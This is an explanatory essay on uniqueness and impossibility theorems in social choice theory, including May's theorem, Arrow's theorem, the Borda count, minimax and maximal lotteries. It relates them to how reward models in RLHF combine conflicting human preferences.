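# Uniqueness theorems for combining preferences, and what they mean for AI that serves many people

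## What it means for axioms to single out one rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine the differing preferences of a group's members into one decision or ranking. Condorcet and Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, largely to study voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. AI researchers have recently taken it up because training a model on human judgments raises the same problem.

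Suppose a user asks an AI model whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. The developer has two candidate answers. One only sets out the arguments on each side, and the other also concludes that the choice belongs to the patient. The developer pays a hundred people to compare them, and sixty prefer the first answer while forty prefer the second. The two groups disagree because they hold different views about death and about what an adviser owes the person asking, not because the forty misread anything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses comparisons like these to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, and then trains the AI to score well on it. One answer therefore scores higher than the other, or the two tie. Either way, the training has settled a conflict between the sixty and the forty, whether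 or not anyone at the company thought of it as a decision.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard methods treat conflicting comparisons as noisy readings of one shared truth. That works well enough when people mostly agree, but when they really disagree, fitting the reward model involves combining their preferences as well as statistical estimation. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values without treating those differences as noise.

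### Profiles, rules and axioms

A profile is the list of everyone's preferences, with one entry per person, so the profile in the example has a hundred entries. An aggregation rule is a function that turns every possible profile into a group choice or a group ranking. It has to return a result for a split of 51 to 49 and for a split of 3 to 97, whichever one actually occurs.

There are many such functions. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles, and for each one a rule can return the first option, the second option or a tie. The counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* therefore gives 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules. Most of them are absurd. One always returns the first option, regardless of the votes. Another returns the second voter's choice unless all three voters agree, in which case it returns the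 option none of them chose.

To choose among the 6,561 rules without being arbitrary, theorists impose axioms, which are precisely stated properties that someone argues an aggregation rule should have. A basic axiom is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if any two people, say Ana and Ben, trade ballots. With three voters, anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option can matter, so the eight profiles reduce to four cases (none, one, two or three votes for the first option) and only 3⁴, or 81, rules remain.

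Two more axioms narrow these to a single rule. Neutrality is the counterpart of anonymity for options: swapping the names of the options swaps them in the result and changes nothing else. The outcome when an option has three votes therefore determines the outcome when it has none, and the outcome at two votes determines the outcome at one, which leaves nine rules. Positive responsiveness requires that if an option wins or ties and one person moves it up, it becomes the sole winner. Suppose an option with two votes out of three did not win. By neutrality, an option with one vote would then win or tie, so a second vote would make it the sole winner, which is a contradiction. So two votes win, and by positive responsiveness three votes win too. Majority rule is the only one of the 6,561 rules left.

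A uniqueness theorem, also called a characterization, proves that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given set of axioms. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule satisfies the set. The famous example is Arrow's theorem, which applies when there are three or more options. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) describes both kinds of theorem by treating each axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. Imposing several axioms means keeping only the rules that belong to every one of these sets. If only one rule remains, the axioms characterize it, and if none remains, the axioms are incompatible.

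The word "axiom" can mislead readers who know it from geometry. Endriss and Schmidtlein write that an axiom is an obviously true property to a mathematical logician, but an obviously desirable one to a social choice theorist. But the desirability is not always obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports that Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and recognized that a rule need not always satisfy all of them. For example, a developer who gave doctors' comparisons double weight on medical questions would violate anonymity, and many sensible people would approve. Someone who rejects anonymity in this case has made no mathematical mistake, so an argument for the axiom has to come from ethics or from the purpose of the decision.

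The Pareto principle is harder to reject. In its weak form, it requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone strictly prefers it. The strong form requires this even if some people are indifferent, as long as at least one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second. A third variant, Pareto indifference, requires the group to be indifferent between two options if every member is. All three variants constrain the group very little when people's preferences conflict. In the case of the two answers about assisted dying, sixty people prefer one and forty prefer the other, so the Pareto principle doesn't determine which the group should prefer. The weak form also permits dictatorship, since a group that always follows one person's preferences will never go against a unanimous strict preference. The classic theorems are interesting largely because such a mild condition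 has strong consequences when combined with other premises.

### Rankings, lotteries and utility numbers

So far each person's entry in the profile has been a preference between two options. With more options it becomes a ranking, which carries no information about the strength of the preferences. Suppose Ana ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses these same drinks to show that her ranking can be written as 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 0, −8. Both sets of numbers are equally correct, because only their order means anything. We can't tell from the ranking whether coffee is nearly as good as tea for her or barely better than milk.

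Lotteries can reveal it. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. John Nash, whose bargaining theorem comes up below, used a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac as his example in 1950. For Ana, set milk at 0 and tea at 1, which is only a choice of scale. Then offer her coffee for certain or a lottery between tea and milk, and vary the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a one-in-five chance of tea, her utility for coffee must be

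⅕ × 1 + ⅘ × 0 = 0.2.

Had she held out for a four-in-five chance of tea, the number would have been 0.8, with the same ranking of the three drinks.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when this procedure succeeds. A person's preferences over lotteries must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity rules out someone who prefers coffee for certain to every lottery between tea and milk, however good the odds. The preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, with everything else in the lottery equal. Finally, the person must care about the final probabilities, not the number of stages in the lottery. If and only if all these conditions hold, outcomes can be given numbers such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted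 average. These numbers are called expected-utility numbers, or von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The numbers are unique only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. If u represents Ana's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. For example, multiplying her numbers by 50 and adding 10 gives milk 10, coffee 20 and tea 60. The lottery she found as good as coffee now has the value ⅕ × 60 + ⅘ × 10 = 20, which still equals the value of coffee.

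Temperature scales work the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales. The ratio between two gaps is meaningful because it is the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Likewise, the fact that coffee has twice the utility of milk for Ana on the second scale means nothing, but her step from coffee up to tea is four times her step from milk up to coffee on both scales, so that comparison is meaningful.

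Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains what such a comparison of steps means in terms of behaviour. Saying that the step from coffee to tea is larger for Ana than the step from milk to coffee means that she would rather toss a coin between tea and milk than have coffee for certain.

### Comparing one person with another

Nothing so far connects Ana's utility scale to anyone else's. Suppose Ben ranks the drinks the other way round, with milk at 1, coffee at 0.9 and tea at 0. If they must order one drink for both of them and choose the one with the largest sum of utilities, the result depends on the units used for each person's scale.

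| Units | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scales run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | coffee |
| Ben's numbers times ten | 1 | 9.2 | 10 | milk |
| Ana's numbers times ten | 10 | 2.9 | 1 | tea |

Each row describes the same two people with the same preferences over the same lotteries, yet each drink has the largest sum in one row. The sum has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of Ana's utility compares in size with a unit of Ben's. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and choices among lotteries do not provide it.

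The first row gives everyone a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the substantive judgment that the gap between best and worst is equally important for every person, even though it may look like the fair default. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social choice mentions a worry that measuring welfare this way may be unfair, because it equates the satisfaction a modest person gets from cheap food with the satisfaction of someone who is pleased only by caviar.

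Different rules need different comparisons between people. A rule that adds utilities needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding a constant to all of Ben's numbers raises all three sums by the same amount and doesn't change the winner. A rule that favours whoever is worst off has to compare levels of utility to identify that person. Harsanyi's example of comparing gains is deciding which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He would ask who would enjoy the concert most, and people make such judgments all the time. Arrow thought these judgments had no meaning, and that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Harsanyi answered that we often get them wrong, especially across cultures, but that being open to error doesn't make a judgment meaningless. He conceded that some cases may be beyond us, such as deciding how much pleasure devotees of an esoteric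 art form really get from it. This concession matters for a developer whose annotators come from many countries, because a comparison between two answers records which one a person prefers, but not how much the choice means to that person relative to anyone else.

### Three theorems

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. This extends the count above from three voters to any number. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each individual, and an observer judging for the group, has expected-utility numbers. If Pareto indifference also holds, then, as Mongin (1994) states the result, the observer's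 utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating, and measured each person's utility relative to what that person gets if they fail to agree. The only solution that satisfies his axioms is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains.

The results are a head count, a sum and a product, each with a proof that no other rule satisfies its axioms. One can view such a proof as a discovery, because people who accept a few modest conditions, each for its own reasons, learn that they have committed themselves to a particular way of combining preferences fairly. A more deflating view is that the proof only restates what they had already accepted. For three voters, accepting anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness already fills in all eight rows of the table that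 defines majority rule.

Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin in partial support of the second view. He wrote that the line between axioms and the rule they characterize is arbitrary in formal terms, since both are conditions on the same function. But he did not think they were interchangeable. A characterization is interesting because we can attach principles to the axioms that we could not easily have read off the rule. Similarly, "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but it took astronomy to discover this.

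How far the axioms justify the rule they single out is a separate question. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish Harsanyi's proof that the observer's utility is a weighted sum from his claim to have given utilitarianism a new foundation. The economist Amartya Sen rejected that claim and judged the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. May's and Nash's theorems also raise the question of whether the surviving rule is a discovery about how to combine preferences fairly or a restatement of the axioms.

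## May's theorem: majority rule between two options

The argument for three voters also works for any number of voters, some of whom may be indifferent. May wrote each person's vote as a number: 1 for someone who prefers option x, −1 for someone who prefers option y, and 0 for someone who is indifferent. A profile is a list of n such numbers, (d₁, …, dₙ). An aggregation rule f turns the list into one number D, which is 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 if they tie. Majority rule returns the sign of the sum d₁ + … + dₙ.

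Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out May's four conditions in this notation:

- Decisiveness: f gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: putting the votes in a different order leaves D unchanged.
- Neutrality: f(−d₁, …, −dₙ) = −f(d₁, …, dₙ), so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if D is 0 or 1 and one person's vote rises while the others stay the same, the new result is 1.

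The last condition is stated only for x, but neutrality extends it to y. May proved that a rule meets all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule. Li (2022) points out in *Formalizing May's Theorem* that decisiveness is already part of the definition of a function, which is why many later statements of the theorem list only the other three conditions.

### The proof

Majority rule meets the conditions because reordering the votes doesn't change their sum, reversing them all reverses its sign, and raising one vote turns a sum of zero or more into a positive one. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) proves in two steps that no other rule meets them.

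Suppose first that x and y have equally many supporters, and let everyone switch sides. Each option still has as many supporters as before, so the new list is a reordering of the old one, and D stays the same by anonymity. D also changes sign by neutrality. It therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero, and the result is a tie.

Now suppose that x has k more supporters than y but doesn't win outright, so that D is 0 or −1. If k of x's supporters switch to y, then y has the lead that x had, so by anonymity and neutrality the result reverses sign and becomes 0 or 1. But y was winning or tied before it gained these votes, so by positive responsiveness y must now win outright, and the result is −1. This contradiction shows that x must win outright.

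With five voters split 3 to 2 in favor of x, the profile is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose some rule gives a tie or a win for y. Because x leads by only one vote, switching the third voter to y reverses the split, giving (1, 1, −1, −1, −1). Option y was at least tied and has gained a vote, so it must now win alone. But the new profile is the old one with the options' names exchanged and the voters reordered, so y must do only as well as x did before, and x did not win alone. Any rule that satisfies all the axioms must therefore choose x when the vote is 3 to 2.

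May's proof starts from a tie. In (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), the two sides are equal, so the result is 0. When the third voter moves from 0 to 1, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and x still wins with each further vote for it. This proof needs a voter who can be indifferent. Holliday and Pacuit's proof uses only outright switches from one option to the other, so it needs only a weaker form of positive responsiveness and also works for ballots that force people to choose. Li has checked the theorem by computer in the proof assistant Coq, and Gammie, in *May's Theorem*, has checked a version due to Sen in Isabelle, so any dispute about the theorem has to be about its premises.

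One easily overlooked premise is that the rule must give an answer for every list of votes. The proof fails if some lists are missing. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) gives an example that works for any even number of voters who are never indifferent and never split equally. With four voters, the rule declares a winner at 4 to 0 and a tie at 3 to 1. It is anonymous and neutral, and it doesn't violate positive responsiveness. If the leading option gains a vote at 3 to 1, it wins unanimously, as positive responsiveness requires. If the trailing option gains one, the split is 2 to 2, which the rule doesn't cover.

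### Dropping one axiom at a time

May also showed that none of the conditions is redundant. For each one, he gave a rule that violates it but satisfies the rest. The table applies three of these rules to five voters, none of whom is indifferent between the two options.

| Rule | Voters 1, 2, 3 for x | Voters 3, 4, 5 for x | Voters 4, 5 for x | Voters 1, 2, 3, 4 for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | x | x | y | x |
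| Voter 1 counts twice | x | tie | y | x |
| x needs two-thirds | y | y | y | x |
| Tie unless unanimous | tie | tie | tie | tie |

If voter 1 counts twice, x wins when voters 1, 2 and 3 support it but only ties when voters 3, 4 and 5 do. Three voters support x in both cases, so the rule violates anonymity. Under the two-thirds requirement, three votes are enough for y but not for x, which violates neutrality. If the group declares a tie whenever it is not unanimous, the result is still a tie after voter 4 joins the first three supporters of x, which violates positive responsiveness.

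Gammie notes that May proved a stronger result in 1953. However one divides the conditions into two sets, some rule satisfies one set and not the other. Accepting some of the conditions therefore never commits anyone to the rest, so each needs its own defence.

### Should the most affected people count more?

Anonymity seems obvious in a national election, but less so when a decision affects some people far more than others. Suppose five neighbours vote on a road. Three would save a few minutes a day, and two would lose their gardens. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may well be in a general election, and strong feelings about an issue generally don't entitle someone to extra power.

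They also show mathematically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that total utility is highest under a weighted majority rule in which each person's weight is proportional to their stake. A person's stake is the difference in utility between getting the preferred option and getting the other one. If each of a road's three supporters gains 1 unit from it and each of its two opponents loses 4, the road is built under majority rule, for a total gain of 3 and a total loss of 8. The weighted vote is 8 to 3 against. Weighting requires measuring stakes on a common scale, an interpersonal comparison that votes don't supply. Even people who favour weighting disagree about how to do it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, find serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend another, based on personal autonomy.

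Weighting the neighbours' votes by what they stand to lose would not be favouritism, because anyone else with the same garden would get the same weight.

A rule that weights votes by stake violates May's version of anonymity because each entry in his profile contains only a vote. If each entry also recorded the person's stake, two neighbours could swap entire entries without changing the result, and the weighted rule would be anonymous.

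### Should both options start level?

Many institutions violate neutrality on purpose. A jury presumes innocence, so the two verdicts don't need the same support. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, cites a footnote in which May accepts that a group might prefer to violate neutrality to entrench constitutional rights.

Protecting an option also protects the people who prefer it. Under the two-thirds requirement in the table, one vote for y cancels two votes for x. The rule is still anonymous because anyone who supports y gets the stronger vote, but that doesn't help someone who needs x. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* defends a three-fifths requirement for new spending and concedes that it privileges the decision not to spend. On this view, the privilege is acceptable if it can be justified, and the justification given is that special interests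 get spending laws passed too easily. This seems right as a reading of May's theorem. Neutrality is a sensible default when there is no reason to treat the options differently, but the theorem can't rule out such a reason.

A rule that maximizes total expected utility can violate both axioms. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) study a union in which each district votes through a representative. The utility-maximizing rule gives the districts different weights and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

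### Why one vote must break a tie

Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity, which requires only that a winning option that gains support remain a winner. Grossi (2021) shows in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that if monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness and nobody is indifferent, the axioms allow any rule that declares a winner when an option reaches a fixed quota and a tie otherwise. With 100 voters, the quota can be anything from 51, which is majority rule, to 101, which no option can reach, so every vote ends in a tie. Holliday and Pacuit observe that a rule that always selects every option satisfies all their other axioms, so positive responsiveness is needed to exclude it.

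The stronger axiom therefore adds the requirement that a single vote always be enough to break a tie. Grossi's notes confirm this by showing that monotonicity is enough to single out majority rule when the number of voters is odd and the rule may never return a tie.

It is not obvious that a single vote should have this power. In an electorate of a million, a result of 500,001 to 499,999 could easily come from a counting error, and a group might reasonably prefer to call it undecided. But most groups can't leave things undecided. The neighbours' road either gets built or it doesn't. If a tie means no road, the procedure as a whole favours one option and violates neutrality. If the neighbours toss a coin, their rule is outside the class May considered, in which the same votes always produce the same result. Majority rule has this problem too, but only when support is exactly equal. So positive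 responsiveness is easier to defend for a group that has to act than for one that can wait and vote again.

Duggan (2017), in *May's theorem in one dimension*, drops the positive responsiveness axiom, which he calls restrictive. He assumes that the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and that voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction. In the simplest version, nobody is indifferent between any two options. A rule then satisfies anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and transitivity of the group's weak preference ("at least as good as") if and only if the number of voters is odd and the rule is majority rule.

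Duggan's result replaces positive responsiveness with transitivity. For example, three voters might rank tax rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, from best to worst, as 20, 10, 30; 30, 20, 10; and 20, 30, 10. If the group declares a tie unless it is unanimous, it ranks 20 above 10 but ties 10 with 30 and 30 with 20. This violates transitivity, because if 10 is at least as good as 30, and 30 is at least as good as 20, then 10 must be at least as good as 20. Majority rule gives the consistent ranking 20, 30, 10. Without the third voter, however, majority rule produces the same ties and the same inconsistency, which is why Duggan's result needs an odd number of voters.

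This strengthens the case for majority rule, because people who doubt that one vote should break a tie may still want a group's ranking to be transitive. But the result covers only disagreements that can be arranged along a line, and transitivity matters only if the group is ranking several options.

### What the votes leave out

May's theorem assumes there are only two options. Saunders objects that this is rarely true of political decisions, since a budget, for example, allows many compromises. A first-round vote or an agenda rule can cut the list to two, but whoever controls that step may effectively decide the outcome. May's axioms apply only after that step, so a fair vote between two badly chosen options satisfies all of them. The theorem doesn't extend to three or more options, because many different rules then satisfy the axioms.

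The votes also don't measure how much people care, so a voter with a slight preference counts as much as one whose livelihood is at stake. Posner and Weyl (2015) argue in *Voting Squared* that majority rule is fair in giving each person an equal chance to influence the outcome, but that it leads to the tyranny of the majority because it doesn't give proportional weight to stronger interests.

A defender of majority rule can answer that if we know only the number of votes on each side, we have no reason to think that the losers care more than the winners. The Rae–Taylor theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, makes this precise. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from being on the winning side and 0 from being on the losing side, and is equally likely beforehand to prefer either option. Majority rule then maximizes everyone's expected utility. But both assumptions can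 fail in ways that people can see in advance. The neighbours know whose gardens are in the way of the road, and some people know before the vote that they will lose.

### When the same people always lose

Suppose 100 people face 100 separate decisions, and the same 51 outvote the same 49 every time. Majority rule satisfies all of May's axioms in each vote, even though the 49 never get their way.

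Now suppose every vote again splits 51 to 49, but new sides form each time, with everyone equally likely to be in the majority. The rule and the tallies are the same, but each person can now expect to win about 51 times. May's axioms don't distinguish between the two societies, because they apply to one decision at a time.

Saunders argues that majority rule is unfair to a permanent minority, whose members know before each vote that they will lose, and he compares it to settling a disagreement with a biased coin. Their votes are formally equal but never affect the result. He also doesn't think the minority should win half the time. In his example, three-quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and one-quarter care about beauty and the environment. It seems unfair for the larger group to win all of four decisions, but tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group twice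 its share. Fairness seems to require that each group win roughly in proportion to its size.

One defence of majority rule is that it satisfies the most people. Saunders tests it with five people who always outvote three. Over eight decisions, majority rule lets someone have their way 40 times, counting each person separately. If the five decided five of the issues and the three decided the other three, the count would fall to 34, but everyone would get their way on some issues. The same calculation for the 51 and the 49, over 100 decisions, gives 51 × 100 = 5,100 under majority rule and 51² + 49² = 5,002 under proportional shares. Majority rule comes out ahead by less than 2 percent, and under it 49 people never get anything they voted for. With a split of 75 to 25 the advantage grows to a fifth, but no split makes it much larger.

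Defenders also point out that permanent minorities are not the norm. According to Saunders, theorists generally agree that majority rule is easiest to justify in a society with many cross-cutting divisions, where people who lose on one issue may win on the next. He accepts this and thinks majority rule may well be the better choice there. The reply is strong, but it depends on a fact about the society that the axioms don't guarantee.

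Another reply is that a group may keep losing because its views are bad. Saunders answers that we should reject the policies of the Ku Klux Klan because they are unjust, and would have to reject them just as firmly if the Klan had a majority. Other minorities, such as cultural groups, may keep losing because they have trouble making their case to the mainstream. Constitutional rights can protect them from the worst outcomes, though this gives up neutrality, but Saunders doesn't think such rights are enough. A minority with secure rights can still lose every ordinary decision about how its town looks or what its taxes pay for.

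His alternative is lottery voting, in which everyone votes and a randomly drawn ballot decides. The 49 would have a 49 percent chance in each decision and could expect to win about 49 of the 100. Lottery voting treats all voters equally and all options equally, and an extra vote always improves an option's chances, so Saunders thinks it captures most of what makes May's axioms attractive. May's theorem covers only rules without chance, so it doesn't count against lottery voting. One worry is that an extremist's ballot may be drawn, and another is that a series of draws may produce inconsistent decisions. Saunders recommends the method only where a lasting minority would otherwise have no influence and no option is terrible.

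A group that rejects chance could take turns, letting the 49 decide some of the issues. But on those issues 49 votes would beat 51, so by May's theorem the procedure can't treat every vote and both options equally while responding positively to support. It has to depend on something besides the current votes, such as who lost last time. Bundling the 100 decisions into packages and voting on those wouldn't help, because the 51 would prefer the package that gives them everything to any compromise, and would win that vote too.

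## Three or more options: different axioms single out different rules

With three options, majority votes can contradict one another. Suppose one person ranks the options a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever option the group picks, two members prefer the same alternative to it. This is called a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle after Condorcet, who described it in 1785. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head votes, and this group has none.

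Cycles may occur in elections but are probably not widespread, according to a summary of 37 empirical studies cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). They become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 15 voters, also cited in the paper, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options but 59 percent with fifty.

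### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority rule. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings into a group ranking, which must be transitive. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, lists its four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a group ranking for every possible profile.
- Pareto principle (weak form): if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
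- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- Arrow's independence: the group ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are three or more options, no rule satisfies all four.

May's theorem explains part of the conflict. Under Arrow's independence condition, each pair of options is in effect a separate two-option vote. If each of these votes satisfies May's axioms, majority rule decides it, and the three voters above produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow's result is stronger because it replaces May's axioms with only the Pareto principle and the absence of a dictator.

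Maskin observes that nearly every rule in use satisfies the first three conditions and that very few satisfy independence. The usual case for independence is that it prevents spoilers. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, 35 percent Kasich and 25 percent Rubio. Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump, so 60 percent of all voters do, but Trump wins if only first places count. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win, even though no voter would have changed how they rank Kasich against Trump.

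### Three answers to one election

Suppose 100 people vote on a, b and c. Thirty rank them a, b, c; thirty rank them b, c, a; twenty-five rank them c, a, b; and fifteen rank them c, b, a. Then a beats b by 55 to 45, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 70 to 30. The margin m(x, y) is the number who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, so m(a, b) = 10, m(b, c) = 20 and m(c, a) = 40.

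Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is the x that minimizes the largest m(y, x) over all other options y. The worst defeats of a, b and c are 40, 10 and 20, so minimax picks b.

In the Borda count, which Borda proposed in 1781, each voter gives an option one point plus one more for every option they rank below it. With three options, that means 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Option c wins with 210 points, ahead of b with 205 and a with 185. Adding up each option's margins against the others gives the same order, with 20 for c, 10 for b and −30 for a.

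A maximal lottery is a lottery p that at least breaks even, on average, against every option. For each option y, the sum of p(x) × m(x, y) over all options x must be zero or more. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. That gives a, b and c probabilities of 20/70, 40/70 and 10/70, or 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. The lottery breaks even exactly against all three:

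- Against a: 4/7 × (−10) + 1/7 × 40 = 0.
- Against b: 2/7 × 10 + 1/7 × (−20) = 0.
- Against c: 2/7 × (−40) + 4/7 × 20 = 0.

It therefore also breaks even against any lottery over the three options. The same calculation solves rock-paper-scissors. If two players each name an option and the winner takes points from the loser equal to the margin between the two options, the maximal lottery is the best way to randomize. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists.

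| Rule | Figure for each option | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | worst defeat | 40 | 10 | 20 | b |
| Borda count | points | 185 | 205 | 210 | c |
| Maximal lottery | probability | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | by chance |

Two of these rules have counterparts in AI training. Halpern and colleagues report that, under idealized conditions, a fitted reward model ranks responses by Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects game-based training with maximal lotteries.

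With only two options, all three rules reduce to majority rule. Each also has a uniqueness theorem.

### Majority rule where there are no cycles

The most direct way to extend May's theorem is to consider only cases without cycles. In *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) consider restricted domains, which are limited sets of preferences that voters might hold. They assume a very large electorate in which nobody is indifferent and impose six axioms. The first three are anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle. The fourth, decisiveness, requires a single winner except in negligibly rare ties. The fifth is contraction independence, Nash's axiom that removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged. It often shares a name with Arrow's independence condition, but the two are different. The sixth, strategy-proofness, requires that no group of voters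 can all gain by misreporting their preferences.

If any rule satisfies all six axioms on a domain, it is majority rule, which picks the Condorcet winner. Majority rule satisfies them exactly when the domain contains no Condorcet cycle, so no rule satisfies all six on a domain that contains one.

The proof begins with two options. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer x to y, but a rule picks y. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule picks x when 40 prefer x and 60 prefer y. In that case, 20 of the 60 who prefer y could pretend to prefer x. The reported split would be 60 to 40 for x, so the rule would pick y, and all 20 would be better off. With more options, if the winner would lose to some other option head-to-head, removing the rest leaves a two-option vote in which the less preferred option wins.

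Horan and colleagues reach the same rule without assuming strategy-proofness. Because the Borda count also satisfies May's axioms, they add contraction independence and adapt positive responsiveness. Under the adapted version, if a chosen option overtakes another on someone's ballot, it stays chosen, the other is not chosen, and no new option joins the winners. The full version also covers several people changing their ballots at once. When nobody is indifferent and a Condorcet winner exists, a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, full positive responsiveness and contraction independence if and only if it picks that winner.

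The result fails on a slightly larger domain. Horan and colleagues show that no rule satisfies the axioms once the domain also includes profiles where a change in one person's ranking would create a Condorcet winner. The exception is three people with strict rankings of three options, where a rule can declare a three-way tie when there is a cycle. These theorems strongly support choosing a Condorcet winner when there is one, but they don't determine what to choose for the 100 voters above.

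### Minimax and the voter who stays home

Holliday and Pacuit cover every election with two or three options, including cycles. They start from May's axioms, with a weak form of positive responsiveness in which a winning option becomes the sole winner if one voter moves it from last place to first. They add four more:

- Positive involvement: a winning option still wins after one more voter joins and ranks it first.
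- Near immunity to spoilers: if x would be the sole winner without y and beats y head-to-head, then adding y cannot make x lose unless y itself wins.
- Homogeneity: a winning option still wins if every voter is duplicated.
- Block preservation: a winning option still wins after six more voters join, one with each possible ranking.

Any rule that satisfies all of these axioms must choose from the minimax winners. The last two axioms are hard to object to, and the proof uses near immunity to spoilers only to show that a Condorcet winner must win.

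In the 100-voter election, that fact and positive involvement are enough to single out b. If the rule picked c, then c would still win after we added 11 voters who rank the options c, b, a, by positive involvement. But b, which had lost to a by 10 votes, would now beat a by 1, and it would still beat c by 9 instead of 20. That would make b the Condorcet winner, so b should win alone, which contradicts c winning. If the rule picked a, adding 21 voters who rank the options a, c, b would make c the Condorcet winner and give the same kind of contradiction. When the margins shrink in the direction of the cycle instead of growing, the proof also needs the other axioms.

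Positive involvement has strong appeal because, without it, people could defeat their favourite option by turning up to vote for it. Many rules that always elect a Condorcet winner violate this axiom. The Borda count satisfies it, along with every other axiom on the list except near immunity to spoilers.

An example from Dasgupta and Maskin shows the violation. Suppose 45 voters rank three options in the order x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. The Borda scores are 245 for x, 210 for y and 145 for z, so x wins. But if z is removed, y wins by 55 to 45, even though z is nobody's favourite and loses to y head-to-head.

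### The Borda count and strength of preference

In 2020, Dasgupta and Maskin used this example to criticize the Borda count. Four years later, Maskin used the same 45 and 55 voters to argue that Arrow's independence condition is too strict. The 45 voters put z between x and y, which suggests they may prefer x to y by a wide margin. The 55 put y directly above x, so their preference is probably weaker.

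Maskin makes this precise by imagining a spectator who has no idea which options are likely to be good. Suppose the spectator knows only that a voter's utilities for x, y and z are 10, 6 and 0 in some order. If z ranks between x and y, the gap between x and y is 10. If z ranks above both, the gap is 6, and if it ranks below both, the gap is 4. Maskin proves that if every assignment of the possible utilities to the options is equally likely, the expected gap is larger when z ranks in between, whatever those utilities are.

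Maskin weakens Arrow's independence condition. His version requires the group ranking of x and y to stay the same only if each person still ranks the two in the same order, with the same number of options between them. Assuming a continuum of voters who are never indifferent between options, he proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and ranking consistency. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of the group ranking when the shares of voters holding each ranking change slightly. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes first when the groups merge.

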